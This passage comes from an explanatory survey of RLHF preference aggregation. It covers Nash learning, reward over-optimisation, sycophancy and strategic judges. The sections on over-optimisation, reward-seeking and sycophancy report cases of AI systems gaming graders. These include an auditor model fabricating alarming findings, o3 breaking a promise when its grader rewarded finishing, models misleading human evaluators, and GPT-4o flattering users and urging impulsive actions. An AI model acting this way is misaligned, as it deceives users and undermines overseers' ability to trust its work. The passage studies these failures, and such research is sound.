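where W is welfare. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any policy within the same distance of the starting point, including the one with the highest welfare. Let x be an answer from the Nash policy and y an answer from that best policy. On average the left side is then at least zero, so the best policy's welfare is at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's, and 1/(4ℓ) equals D. The result holds however the developer chose the pairs to compare, which is the main advantage over Bradley–Terry training. It describes the exact solution of the game, though, and training only approximates it.

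### Several answers instead of one

The methods so far give every user the same policy. If two equally large groups prefer opposite answers, and each values its preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0, no single policy can average above 1/2, but giving each group its preferred answer achieves 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to systems that know something about their users. The developer names groups in advance, and a user may belong to several. The method keeps a lottery for each group, combines the lotteries of each user's groups, and updates them after that user's single comparison.

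With enough data, the distortion within every group is at most D, measured against the best single policy for that group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite that the policy is allowed to choose, the group's distortion approaches 1. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but small groups need a larger total sample. In a test that simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning.

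Other researchers fit several reward models, usually one for each group of judges with similar demographics or choices. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) then trains one policy to maximize the lowest expected reward among the groups. This protects minorities, but a group that is hard to please can determine the outcome for everyone. The method also needs scores that are comparable between groups. Judges' comparisons leave the level of each group's scores arbitrary, so the convention that sets the level can change which group appears worst off.

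Halpern and colleagues avoid sorting the judges by using a *pairwise-calibrated ensemble*, a small set of reward models whose combined votes match the judges' split on each pair. If 75% of judges prefer one answer, models with 75% of the weight should score it higher. Three reward models, one for each judge's ranking, can reproduce the three-judge cycle exactly. But matching the splits doesn't guarantee that the models represent real people, because different sets of rankings can produce the same splits.

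Someone still has to decide how to use the ensemble. Halpern and colleagues list several options: the system can show several answers together, write a consensus statement, follow the reward model closest to what the user asks for, or pick one at random each time. Each option is in effect a different voting rule. If the judges split 75 to 25, showing both answers gives the two sides equal space, while picking at random shows the minority's answer a quarter of the time.

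Letting users choose removes part of the problem, but it may narrow the information they see and reinforce what they already believe. It also leaves out other people affected by the answer. When a user asks for help deceiving someone, the developer still has to settle on one standard.

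## What goes wrong when a learned score is optimised hard

In a random sample of answers, the reward model's overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel out. They don't cancel out among the highest-scoring answers, because an answer is more likely to reach the top if the reward model has overrated it. A developer who optimises the score therefore selects for overestimates as well as for quality.

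*Over-optimisation* means optimising a learned score so hard that the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". An inaccurate reward model does not always cause over-optimisation. Two reward models can be equally accurate on ordinary pairs of answers and give very different results in training, depending on which answers they overrate. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) therefore measures accuracy on fixed pairs separately from the quality of the trained policy, as several earlier evaluations had done.

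### The best of a hundred answers

Suppose the true values of answers follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. It then picks the better of two random answers 75% of the time, which is respectable for a reward model. Now suppose we use it to choose the best of 100 answers.

The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51. Each score is the sum of two such draws, one for true value and one for error, so its standard deviation is √2 and the highest of 100 scores averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Value and error have the same variance, so on average each contributes half of the winner's score, or about 1.8.

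Selection still helped, since an average answer is worth 0, but a perfect reward model would have reached 2.5. With 10,000 answers, the winner's score averages 5.4 and its true value 2.7, so the gap between them grows but quality keeps rising. Independent, normally distributed error therefore explains why scores overstate quality, but not why quality would fall.

### When extreme errors are too common

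The outcome can be much worse if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If the true value is not heavy-tailed, a very high score is then usually due to the error alone, so the highest-scoring answers are ordinary ones with very large scoring errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that under some further conditions, including independence, the expected true value of answers above a score threshold falls back to the average as the threshold rises, so extreme optimisation gives no improvement.

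A KL penalty does not always prevent a policy from exploiting errors in the learned score. Suppose the chance that an answer's score is too high by more than t is 1/t³. Under the starting policy, one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000, and these errors average 1,500. A new policy that produces such answers 1% of the time raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. A policy that produces answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 answers raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of 0.0003. Neither policy gives better answers than the original. If scores followed a standard normal distribution, raising the average by 15 would require a divergence of at least 112, which would incur a much larger penalty.

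Kwa and Thomas also give a reassuring result. If value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without bound. This result requires independence. Suppose the reward model makes large errors only on answers whose true value is between −1 and 1, and scores all others perfectly. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these answers, so the expected true value never exceeds 1, however hard the developer selects for high scores.

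Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts by a chat model, the larger reward model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. The researchers also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best string they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from the original policy and score about 0.02 higher. Such reward models seem to be light-tailed, although nobody can search all possible texts. Other rewards may be heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues give financial returns as an example. Capping the reward would remove the tail, but a trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss.

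### The curves of 2022

Measuring over-optimisation directly would require fresh human judgments at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model instead of human judges. They treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of quality and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a policy against each. At every point in the optimisation, they could compare the smaller model's score with the gold score.

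The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score being optimised kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let α and γ be constants fitted to the data. The gain in gold score was close to

Best-of-N: d(α − γd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − γ ln d)

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2γ) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/γ − 1) and bends down more gradually. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

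Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy, as measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N did before it reached the same gold score, and also before it over-optimised. Best-of-N stays close to what the starting policy would write, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the one before. The two methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the score being optimised. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimise.

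Larger reward models had a smaller γ, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much new data helped substantially, but repeating the same data four times did not. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

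Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to random error, as in the example with 100 answers. This error lowers α. They attribute the fall itself mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from, where its scores stop tracking quality. This fits Kwa and colleagues' finding of light tails, because these errors depend on the answer.

The experiment's data contained no disagreement, because a single gold model labelled every pair and always chose the answer it scored higher. This is an important limit for the study of aggregation. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* showed that finer features can expose preferences that no score can fit, so larger reward models may help less when judges are divided.

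### Newer models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how far a developer can optimise a learned score with a given amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models they trained had 0.6 to 4 billion.

Their theory treats the true values of answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. The best of n such draws is at most about σ√(2 ln n) above average. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different answers, and it provides no information about any others. No method can therefore expect to do better than finding the best of those 2M. A policy that moves by a KL divergence of at most K also cannot gain more than σ√(2K). Together these give

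gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The limit on K should then grow roughly as ln(pM). Ten times as many comparisons justify an increase of only about 2.3 in the KL divergence. Data also have sharply diminishing returns. If p is 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about a quarter.

In the experiments, the peak gold score followed this pattern closely. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57%. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the two curves can hardly be distinguished for this model. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and a reweighting of finished answers that imitates training with a KL penalty. They leave tests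 with human judges and actual policy training to future work.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds over-optimisation in RLHF, in DPO and in selection among finished answers. It also affects rewards from AI judges. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they rewarded each investigation separately, the model learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Having the AI judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better, but they still had to include harmless models in the training to keep false alarms rare.

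### Length and style

Length is the best-known feature that policies exploit. Longer answers often contain more information, so judges tend to prefer them. Suppose every answer in the data is between 50 and 300 words long, and the reward model learns that each extra hundred words adds half a point. It will then score a 2,000-word answer 8.5 points above a 300-word one, other things being equal, although no judge saw an answer that long. Gao and colleagues report that optimised policies in other InstructGPT experiments wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better.

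Even within the range of responses that judges saw, a policy can raise its score by padding its answers if the reward model rewards length instead of information. Confident phrasing and tidy formatting can raise the score in the same way.

Human evaluation doesn't automatically catch this bias, because the evaluators may share it. According to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), researchers have widely adopted evaluations that control for length. Such a correction works only for features that someone has thought to measure. It can also overcorrect, since some questions need long answers.

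### Narrowing beyond what judges want

The policy can also become too narrow. A high tilt strength can cause preference collapse, in which one side's view nearly disappears, even when every score is accurate. Errors in the scores make the problem worse. Halpern and colleagues warn that seemingly minor mistakes in the reward model can become large ones in the policy.

Suppose a model can give ten answers to a request for a poem, and judges like them all equally. The fitted scores should be equal, but with limited data they might run from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. If the starting policy gives all ten equally often, then at a tilt strength of 1 the top answer appears 15% of the time, close to the 10% it would get if the scores were equal. At a strength of 10 it appears 63% of the time and the top three account for 95%, so errors in the scores have made the output much more uniform than the judges'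 preferences would.

When judges are divided, a small error in the learned score can change which answer the policy favours. If 55% prefer one answer and 45% another, the correct score gap is 0.20. A policy that starts out giving both answers equally often, optimised at a strength of 10, will give the majority's answer 88% of the time. If the score gap is off by 0.3 in the minority's favour, the policy will instead give the minority's answer 73% of the time.

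To detect this kind of narrowing, developers have to sample many answers to the same prompt and compare their variety with the spread of the judges' opinions. The average score and accuracy on pairs don't show it.

### Models that aim to please their grader

A policy can exploit a reward model without representing it, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate the score deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. By 2026, some models were reasoning explicitly about how their outputs would be graded.

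*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader is whatever process scores the outputs. Ordinary tests cannot detect reward-seeking, because behaviour aimed at a high score and behaviour aimed at doing the task well look the same whenever the grader rewards good work.

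The researchers therefore made two copies of the model and changed what each believed by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the copies behave differently, the difference shows whether the grader's or the leadership's preferences influence the model more.

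They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. Sensitivity to the grader also tended to rise on 14 coding tests about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

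Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, and cannot rule out that differences between the sets of documents influenced the results. The grader in their documents was an automated scorer of code, so the results do not show that training on human comparisons has the same effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it limits how far the finding generalises more than it casts doubt on the o3 results.

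One explanation for the o3 trend is that working out what the grader will reward helps in many tasks, while most other habits help in only a few. *Physics of RL*, an essay built on a toy mathematical model, predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely for this reason. In the model, reward-seeking can become the dominant behaviour even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough.

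In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, set out a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Their method, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It is meant to let developers identify which pressure spreads an unwanted trait and change that part of the training, instead of penalising the behaviour after it appears.

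### What the remedies leave unsolved

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect as early stopping in their experiments. It made the gold score level off sooner but did not improve it at any given distance from the starting policy. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Both remedies limit the damage if the developer knows where to stop, but the reward model's score cannot show where that is because it keeps rising after the gold score peaks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking the finished system against held-out human judgments and adversarial prompts. But a reward-seeking model that recognises a test may do well on it and behave differently elsewhere.

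**Ensembles.** Developers can train several reward models and use their average score, or a cautious score that falls when the models disagree. In the example with 100 answers, averaging four models with independent errors raises the winner's expected true value from 1.8 to 2.2. If half of each model's error variance comes from errors they all share, four models raise it only to 2.0, and adding more cannot raise it above 2.05. Reward models trained on the same comparisons probably share many errors, including any preference the judges had for longer answers. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

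**Fresh comparisons.** New judgments on the policy's latest answers correct the reward model where it has begun to fail. If the coefficients in Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning stay the same in every round and the distances add up, splitting the training into k rounds with a new reward model each time adds γd ln k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two then helps as much as going from two to four. The shortfall from random error remains. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that retraining on updated feedback slows over-optimisation, but by less each time. Each extra round also takes up the judges' time. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes a less demanding alternative, which uses information from the policy itself to make small updates to the reward model during training.

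New comparisons can correct a reward model that predicts the judges' preferences wrongly, but they don't fix the judges' own mistakes. In an early experiment with human feedback, a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without doing so. Judges watching from the same angle would have kept rewarding this behaviour, however many more comparisons they made.

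## Judges who are mistaken, misled or strategic

A reward model that predicted every comparison perfectly would reproduce whatever was wrong with the comparisons. Judges may like an answer for a bad reason, miss an error they couldn't check for, or misstate their preferences to get the result they want. They may also be careful and honest but unlike the people who will use the system.

### How training amplifies agreement

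*Sycophancy* means endorsing a user's stated or implied belief at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic model may accept a false premise, or abandon a correct answer when the user asks whether it is sure. Shapira and colleagues work out when training on a learned score makes this more common. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The optimal policy π* at tilt strength β then satisfies

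average of A under π* − average of A under π₀ = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

where the covariance is over answers from the starting policy π₀. Training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr)/Z, so agreement spreads if the agreeing answers tend to have the larger multipliers.

If a share p of the starting policy's answers agree with the user, the right-hand side equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among agreeing and correcting answers. Suppose 30% of answers agree at the start, all agreeing answers score 1, and all correcting answers score 0.5. Training then raises agreement to 41% at β = 1 and to 84% at β = 5. If the starting policy almost always corrects the user, p(1 − p) is near zero, so the same gap in scores changes its behaviour much less.

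Under weak optimisation, the change in agreement is roughly βp(1 − p) times the difference between the two groups' average scores. Agreement therefore increases if agreeing answers score higher on average, which is the *mean-gap condition*. Under strong optimisation, the change depends more on the few highest scores. Suppose half of the answers agree, and 99% of those score 0 while 1% score 3, for an average of 0.03. The correcting answers all score 0.5. At β = 1 agreement falls to 42%, but at β = 3 the rare high scores raise it to 95%.

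The gap in scores comes from the judges. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one bear on it directly, so Shapira and colleagues summarise the judges' bias over these mixed pairs:

B = average of ln[P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins)]

If the judges' choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, B equals the gap in average scores. Otherwise, a positive B guarantees a positive gap if B is large compared with the model's errors on mixed pairs. Counting wins is not enough to determine the sign of the gap. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed comparisons overall, yet B is about −0.09, and weak optimisation makes the model agree less.

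Judges can reward agreement both with a user who believes something and with a user who believes the opposite, so data balanced between the two sides can still teach a model to agree with users. Judges may find agreement kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias towards agreement should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it.

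Researchers tested whether reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a cue such as a user's tentative wrong answer, and had a language model write 64 answers agreeing with the cue and 64 correcting it for each question. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As predicted, when best-of-N selection used a larger N, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. However, the experiment started from finished reward models, so it does not show that human judges caused the bias.

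Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied human choices in three public datasets. They had a language model grade how far each answer validated the user's claims and whether the claims warranted validation. The grader matched human labels on about 92% of a test sample. The two answers were equally agreeable in roughly half of the pairs or more. Where they differed, judges chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in two of the datasets and 52% in the third. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly.

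Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people generally prefer flattery. But they audited the labels without training a model on them, and training can turn a weak preference into a strong tendency. If a reward model learned the 59% as a flat bonus for agreement, the bonus would be ln(59/41), or 0.36. At a tilt strength of 10, that would move a policy from agreeing half the time to agreeing 97% of the time. The outcome depends largely on whether the reward model learns to reward agreement only with users who are right, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a dataset full of valid claims may teach it to reward agreement in general.

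### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

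The update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight.

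Thumbs ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement produces the most sycophancy. The episode fits their conjecture but cannot confirm it, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test of each.

The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But this trial measured ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use, so it again relied on approval from the kind of judge whose approval had helped to cause the problem. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and said that it would let concerns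 about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers looked good.

### Taking the reward for agreement away

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction to the score. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy did, they find the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum. Developers can reach it by subtracting a penalty from the score of every agreeing answer:

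λ = (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if this is negative. In the first example above, the penalty is 0.5. It cancels the gap in scores exactly, and agreement stays at 30%. Since λ differs from prompt to prompt, a practical version would use a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief, and hold agreement steady on average.

The method needs a detector for answers that endorse the user's belief. People often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse one by selective framing, so any detector will make mistakes. A policy trained against the detector will learn to exploit those mistakes, just as it exploits a reward model. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false. Even with a perfect detector, the correction only stops training from adding sycophancy and doesn't remove any that the starting policy already had. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with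 the correction, although they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

Replacing human judges with AI ones can move the problem into the grading rubrics. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to reward sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They trained one small model on each rubric and another on an opposite rubric that suppressed the same value. Models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to suppress them. With randomly chosen values, promoting the value sometimes raised this rate and sometimes lowered it.

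Sycophancy can also increase after training. When the researchers placed a short profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested. The average rise was 7 percentage points, with a range from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Better judges alone would not remove this effect, because the profile changes the prompt and not the score.

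### Judges who cannot check the answer

Pooling many judgments helps only if judges are right more often than wrong. Suppose a model gives one correct answer and one wrong but more convincing answer, and each judge has a 40% chance of spotting the error and otherwise picks the wrong answer. The wrong answer then wins 60% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.41 higher. Majority voting makes this worse. If judges err independently, the wrong answer wins the vote 65% of the time with three judges and about 98% of the time with 101. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a larger jury is more reliable if each member is more likely right than wrong, and less reliable if each is more likely wrong.

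Training could also teach the policy to write errors that people miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports experiments in which this seemed to happen. People answered questions about long texts with a model's arguments in front of them, or judged whether a model's programs worked. After the model was trained with RLHF, they approved of more of its outputs, which were not necessarily more correct, and made more mistakes in judging them.

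These experiments are weaker evidence than they first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. In the programming task, for example, the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for each problem. When Chandna and colleagues fixed the bugs in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. It remains unsettled how strongly ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, since one failed replication covers only one setting.

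Judges may also have a poor grasp of their own choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had people compare unfamiliar texts and then secretly swapped some of their preferences. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps, an effect psychologists call *choice blindness*. Asking judges to confirm or explain their choices is therefore a weak check on the data. The original choices were not necessarily arbitrary, though, because a person can have a good reason for a choice and forget it.

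Wu also tested 15 language models as judges. They detected nearly all swaps when their earlier reasoning was still visible, but missed more than half once Wu removed it, which suggests that they had been matching text instead of relying on a stable preference. Wu then corrupted half of the preferences used to train a reward model. Best-of-N selection did no better than picking an answer at random, yet the reward model's score for the selected answers kept rising. The failure is unsurprising, because if half of the labels are reversed at random, every answer wins half of its comparisons and the data carry no information.

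### Who the judges are

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) assume that every judge's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that the system faces the same mix of two-way choices in use as in training. They prove that a model fitted to the pooled comparisons then has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a model that settles each choice by picking one of its labelers at random and doing what that person would do. A group's influence therefore equals its share of the labels, whatever its share of the users.

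Suppose a group makes up 30% of users but supplies 60% of the labels, and its members prefer one answer while everyone else prefers the other. If the starting policy is evenly split, the trained policy gives the group's answer 60% of the time at a tilt strength of 1 and 98% of the time at 10. If the group supplied only 30% of the labels, matching its share of users, the figures would be 30% and 0.02%. Under strong optimisation, a moderate imbalance in recruitment can almost completely reverse which answer the policy gives.

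Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited three datasets that used different kinds of judge. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which judges preferred the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Judges | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers choosing as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
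| Chatbot Arena | Visitors comparing language models | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena would learn to favour answers that agree with a user's invalid moral claims, while one trained on Community Alignment would learn to slightly favour answers that push back. The preference for agreement roughly doubled from low-stakes to high-stakes claims in Chatbot Arena, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF. The datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and judging tasks, so differences between the judges may account for only part of the contrast. Visitors to Chatbot Arena pick the answer they like best, whereas annotators on a project about diverse values may think more about what a good answer would be.

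Choosing whose answers to keep changes the result, even within one dataset. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some responses are not preferences, because people will answer a question when they have no opinion or make up an opinion on the spot. They measured how inconsistent individual judges were in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent judges reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

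Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency biased judgments in a particular direction, so removing it can shift the averages, whereas removing pure noise would mainly make them more precise. If developers keep inconsistent judges, guesses influence the standard. But removing these judges changes whose views the pool represents if some groups of people answer less consistently than others.

Training on a representative pool of annotators can still serve some of its members badly. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 Community Alignment annotators and calculated how well different training methods would serve each of them. Pooled RLHF and maximising total welfare each left some annotators worse off than if the system had chosen between answers at random. Adding a constraint could guarantee every annotator a minimum level of welfare, but average welfare fell as the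 minimum rose, mostly because of a small number of annotators with unusual preferences.

### What a judge gains by exaggerating

The judges discussed so far report what they think. An and Du point out that judges have reasons to misreport their views once they understand how the system combines their answers. A contractor who will never use the product has little to gain from misreporting, but a user whose ratings train the model, or a juror whose choices direct money, may gain a good deal.

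In the earlier example, 60% of judges ranked the options A, B, C, but B came first with a Borda score of 0.7 against 0.6 for A. Now suppose some of A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B. Each of them lowers B's score without affecting A's, so A comes first if more than 20% of all judges do this, which is more than a third of A's supporters.

Fitting a separate reward model for each judge and adding their scores doesn't prevent this. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two judges. Judge 1 cares only about how detailed an answer is, and judge 2 cares only about how friendly it is. Answer a scores 0.5 on both qualities, and answer b scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on friendliness.

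| Answer | Value to judge 1 | Value to judge 2 | True total | Judge 1's false report | Total with the false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both judges are honest, the system picks a. Judge 1 can pretend to dislike friendliness as much as they like detail, by choosing less friendly answers in the comparisons. The system then picks b, which raises Judge 1's value from 0.5 to 0.75 but lowers the true total from 1 to 0.75. MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group, can be manipulated in the same way. In the worst case, a single judge among many can eliminate nearly all of the achievable welfare by claiming to care intensely about a feature that nobody values but that distinguishes their favourite answer.

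A method is *strategyproof* if no judge can ever do better by misreporting. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary pooled RLHF approaches this under their assumptions, provided each judge always picks the option they prefer. Their system settles two-way choices, whereas the Borda example picks one winner from a list. A supporter of A who falsely claims to prefer C to B will therefore get C more often when the choice is between B and C. Judges with mild preferences can still gain influence by exaggerating, for example by always picking the better answer when they would honestly pick it 60% of the time.

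Payments are another way to keep judges honest. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism charges each participant for the loss that their report causes the others. In the example with two judges, judge 1's honest report causes judge 2 no loss, since judge 2 alone would also choose a. The false report makes judge 2 lose the whole 0.5, so judge 1 would pay 0.5 to gain 0.25. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) extends this idea to dividing resources based on comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older schemes, such as Bayesian truth serum, that reward honest opinions when nobody knows the right answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical and look for a method without them.

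### Honesty, welfare and the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without payments or further assumptions, any strategyproof method (one in which no judge can gain by misreporting) achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, where k is the number of judges. With ten judges the limit is a tenth, and more data does not raise it.

The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, a strategyproof rule that can choose among three or more options must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always decides. Suppose one of k judges is the dictator and values option a at 1 and option b at slightly less, while the others value b at 1 and a at almost nothing. The dictator picks a, for a total value of about 1, although b would have given nearly k. Adding chance to the rule does not remove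 this problem, because a strategyproof lottery can only mix dictatorships with rules that choose between two fixed options, and those two may be worthless to everyone.

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a small incentive to lie. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works in three steps:

1. It fits a separate set of feature weights to each judge's comparisons. These are the maximum likelihood estimates (MLEs) of the name. It also works out how uncertain each set is.
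2. For each feature, it takes the median of the judges' weights.
3. It chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the uncertainty.

Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. Suppose three judges give caution weights of 2, 1 and −1. The average is 0.67, so a system using it would be cautious. If the third judge claimed a weight of −10, the average would drop to −2.33 and the system would become reckless. The median is 1 in both cases. A judge can move the median only by reporting a weight on the other side of it, which moves the result away from what the judge wants.

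This argument works feature by feature, so it requires a policy that can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. Under that assumption the method would be exactly strategyproof if it knew the judges' reported weights. In practice it has to estimate them, and estimation errors leave some room for manipulation. With d features and n comparisons from each judge, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees are

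gain from lying ≤ κ√(d/n)

loss of welfare ≤ √(d/k) + κ*k√(d/n)

Here κ and κ* are small if a judge's comparisons cover the relevant kinds of answer well. For welfare, the comparisons need to cover only what the best policy would do, but for honesty they must cover everything any policy could do, because a lie might steer the system toward any policy. Adding judges shrinks the first part of the welfare loss but enlarges the second. If the number of judges doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part the same.

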